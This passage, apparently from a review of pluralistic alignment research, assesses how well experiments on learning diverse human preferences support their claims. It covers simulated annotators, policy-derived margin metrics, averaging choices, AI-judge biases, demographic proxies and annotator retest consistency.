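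Maximising average reward and maximising wins in pairwise comparisons can lead to different policies, even if one reward function explains every choice. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ have rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving y₃. However, always giving y₃ wins 50.5% of comparisons between the two policies. A developer who uses Nash learning is therefore choosing to maximise wins instead of average reward, as well as making weaker assumptions about people's preferences.

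## What the experiments measure and how far their results carry

Most tests of methods for diverse preferences use simulated annotators, whose tastes the researchers fixed in advance. Many also score policies with numbers calculated from trained policies' probabilities. Real people are less consistent than simulated ones, and researchers don't yet know how much of the disagreement in preference datasets would remain if they asked the same people again. The models tested are small, and the papers on EM-DPO, MixDPO and MoPLEx report no tests with live users and no use in a product.

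### Where the disagreement comes from

| Dataset | Who disagrees | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 real people | 68,371 rated responses |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 real people in five countries | 233,319 comparisons |
| GlobalOpinionQA, as used for EM-DPO | 1,500 simulated people from four countries | 48,000 comparisons |
| Persona | 1,586 invented people, played by GPT-4 | 317,200 comparisons |
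| UltraFeedback, as used for MoPLEx | Four scoring criteria | 4,512 rankings |

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. They also ran 33 country studies to keep a few countries from dominating the rest of the data. The dataset still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same responses. If older participants gave lower ratings, the reason could be their prompts rather than their tastes. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. This kept length from distorting the ratings, but PRISM therefore provides little evidence about disagreement over length, the most common source of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

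Community Alignment shows disagreement more directly, because at least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so a method has much more data from which to infer someone's type. (The *MixDPO* paper gives a lower annotator count, 3,196.) However, Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, had a model write responses that deliberately differ in values, so the rate of disagreement doesn't show how often people disagree about ordinary chatbot answers.

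To test EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues used national polls to simulate people. In one poll, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers, 13% opposed it and 3% gave no opinion, so a simulated Mexican gives each answer with those probabilities. The researchers then marked a random other answer as rejected. As described, each simulated person answers every question independently, so a simulated Mexican who opposes using the army is no more likely than any other to distrust the police. Real people's opinions are correlated, and a method needs those correlations to find types of people within a country. Chidambaram and colleagues suggested that EM-DPO's wide margins came from such structure, but their simulation did not include it.

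The test questions were also rewordings of the training questions, so the results don't show how well the policies would predict opinions on new topics. No policy could have scored 100%. On the army question, the best possible policy ranks the answers by popularity and gets 90.5% of the Mexican comparisons right. The maximum score is lower where opinion is more divided, which leaves less room for one method to beat another.

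Persona has richer characters, but their choices come from GPT-4. To check how well GPT-4 imitates them, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas, four people to each. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People and GPT-4 evidently have similar ideas about how a retired churchgoer, for example, would choose, but the experiment did not test whether retired churchgoers choose that way.

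*PLURAL* (2026), which presents a dataset built from international values surveys, suggests that real answers make better training data than synthetic ones. For India, its survey-based data aligned models more effectively than data generated from synthetic personas. However, the persona collection had only about 1,300 personas linked to India, which yielded about 5,500 comparisons. The survey-based dataset has far more, so a fair test has to account for the difference in size.

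UltraFeedback least resembles a population of real people. Li and colleagues treated its four criteria as separate types, but a real person weighs all four at once, and the scores came from an AI model.

### Scores calculated from the policy itself

The paper on *MixDPO* describes preference margins as grounded in human judgement, because people made the comparisons. But the policy determines the size of each margin, so a less accurate policy can have a wider average margin. Suppose one policy orders nine of ten pairs correctly and one wrongly, all by a gap of 0.5. Another orders six correctly by a gap of 3 and four wrongly by a gap of 2. The second has a wider average margin (1.0 against 0.4) but lower accuracy (60% against 90%).

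Mixtures of policies get a further advantage because, for each group, Chidambaram and colleagues report whichever policy has the widest margin on that group's test data. A method with four policies therefore gets four attempts, while plain DPO gets one. If the four were equally good and their random errors were independent, the best score would be too high by about one standard error on average. Policies tested on the same examples tend to err together, so the real bias is probably smaller. Choosing the policy on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias.

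A type can have zero regret because its policy learned nothing about its preferences. If that policy still equals the reference policy, its implicit reward is zero for every response, so the type's regret is zero whatever the shared policy does, and the type appears perfectly served. In the poll experiment, one of the four types had zero regret under all three methods. Its members may have been easy to please, or their policy may have hardly changed from the reference policy.

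A measure from outside the trained policies, such as the held-back ratings in the coffee experiment, avoids this.

### Averages that hide a small group

The choice of average can change which of two methods scores higher. In this invented example, each percentage is the share of a group's comparisons that a policy predicts correctly.

| | Comparisons | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 80% | 76% |
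| Small group | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| Micro average | | **76.0%** | 75.4% |
| Macro average | | 60% | **73%** |

Method A predicts the small group's choices less accurately than chance, but it scores higher than method B on the micro average, which weights every comparison equally. Method B scores higher on the macro average, which weights both groups equally.

Macro averages depend on how the researcher draws the groups. If someone split the large group into three groups with the same accuracy, method A's macro average would rise from 60% to 70% without any change in the policy. Reporting the worst-served group separately avoids this, but that group often has the least data. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, and it is larger if only a few people made them. The experiments with *MixDPO* used 425 test examples per dataset, so a group that supplied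 5% of them would have had about 21.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends choosing the type of average that suits the claim, and publishing group sizes and uncertainty with it. A developer can use a micro average to support a claim to serve most users well, but needs the results for each group to claim that no group fares badly.

### AI judges

Many of the win rates in this field come from a language model that compares two responses. High overall agreement with people, the usual defence of such judges, is little evidence that they assess minority preferences correctly. A judge that always picked the response the majority prefers would also have high overall agreement, but it would mark down every answer written for a minority.

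In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested how a standard AI judge handles pairs of responses on which annotators disagree. On MultiPref, the judge declared a winner for 73.8% of these pairs and 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. The judge's verdicts therefore gave little indication of which pairs annotators disagreed on.

When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge also tended to favour compliance, choosing the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, its scores averaged 8.48 out of 10 for responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 for those that asked the user what they meant. It would therefore give a lower score to a policy that asks before answering, although asking is one way to serve people with different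 wishes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, and they trained reward models to detect them. The best one scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. Removing these prompts makes sense when testing general ability, but a test of methods for diverse preferences needs them.

### Demographic groups as stand-ins for preferences

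Researchers often check fairness by comparing results across ages, genders or countries, because datasets record them. This can miss the people a policy serves badly. Suppose 60% of every age group wants a long answer and 40% wants a short one. A policy that always gives the long answer fails 40% of each group, but a table of results by age would show no difference between the groups.

Comparing countries has the same weakness, because the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues found that values varied widely within each country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* treats demographic labels as useful for defining and auditing a population, but not as evidence of what any member of it thinks.

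Demographic groups still matter for fairness, because a policy that works badly for older people is a problem even if age is a poor predictor of what they want. But equal results across groups don't show that a policy has handled disagreement well.

### Would the same people disagree again?

Ann and Ben would still disagree about the necklace answers next week, but Dan, who misread one, would probably change his vote. A method can learn tastes only from stable disagreements like Ann and Ben's. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) classifies the sources of annotator disagreement and likewise separates systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

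In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues concluded that annotators disagree more because of taste than because of error. They based this on their own reading of the pairs that divided annotators, and did not ask the same annotators to judge the pairs again. A difference in length can explain why two people disagreed, but it doesn't show that either would make the same choice again. In about a fifth of the sampled cases, the prompt was ambiguous, so the annotators may have been judging answers to different questions. The best evidence for differences in taste comes from pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

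*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want a chatbot to use what it remembers about them, gives more direct evidence from a retest. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable to include in their tests.

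A retest also helps developers interpret disagreement between people. Suppose everyone picks the response they really prefer 80% of the time. Two answers from the same person to the same comparison then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), as in the retest. Answers from two different people also match 68% of the time if they share a preference, but 32% of the time if their preferences are opposite. If different people agreed on 56% of comparisons, one in three pairs of people would have opposite preferences. Without the retest, a developer would see only the 44% disagreement, and might not realise that people would disagree 32% of the time even if they all had the same preferences.

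In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated judgements in existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

They then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They judged that in 25 the person had no real preference to report, as with the greeting. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot, depending on what stood out at the time. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.

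These results don't mean that a fifth of PRISM is noise. The repeated exchanges are a tiny and unusual part of the dataset, and some are greetings. PRISM participants also rated responses side by side, so a response could score lower because the others were better. Most training methods use only which of two responses scored higher, and that order can stay the same when both scores change.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts are. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer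 that inconsistency biases results instead of averaging out. Part of the pattern could come from the scale, though, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will automatically look consistent.

Demographics, ideology and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by screening annotators for those traits. Annotators who answer consistently may still disagree because one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Both would pass a retest, but the remedy for their disagreement may be clearer instructions rather than a separate policy for each.

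Ghafouri and colleagues accept that unstable choices can still be useful, since someone who picks a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a trained model. But instability matters when interpreting tests with simulated people, such as the personality experiment for EM-DPO, because those people have fixed tastes and their errors follow exactly the formula the method assumes.

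### Replication, scale and deployment

Li and colleagues came closest to independently replicating EM-DPO when they used it as a baseline and found that it recovered types no better than chance. The result is a useful warning, but their experiment differed from the original in using a model with 0.6 billion parameters instead of seven billion, different data, and a set-up designed to test their own method. EM-DPO's main advantage is that it can combine an annotator's choices without being told the annotator's type, but UltraFeedback has no annotators whose choices it could combine. Soft Preference Learning was also tested as a baseline for a rival method, with mixed results.

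Most of the training experiments used models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The largest of these are about a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. MoPLEx's results for a 34-billion-parameter model concern only the accuracy of its shortcut for estimating scores, not training. Zhang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in their work on Community Alignment, but with standard methods such as DPO.

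Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. MixDPO's gains were significant with Pythia-2.8B but not with Llama-3.2-1B, so the choice of base model already matters at this scale. A larger model might learn several groups' preferences without the compromises that a small model's limited capacity requires. It might also adapt so well to a short description of the user that a special training method would add little. The experiments so far don't show which of these is more likely.

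The experiments predict recorded choices and include no live tests, so they also don't show whether people would be happier with the resulting assistant. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls for studies of whether users can discover other views, steer a system predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them. A policy chosen for someone's inferred type could fail to allow such corrections, even if the inference is right for most people of that type.
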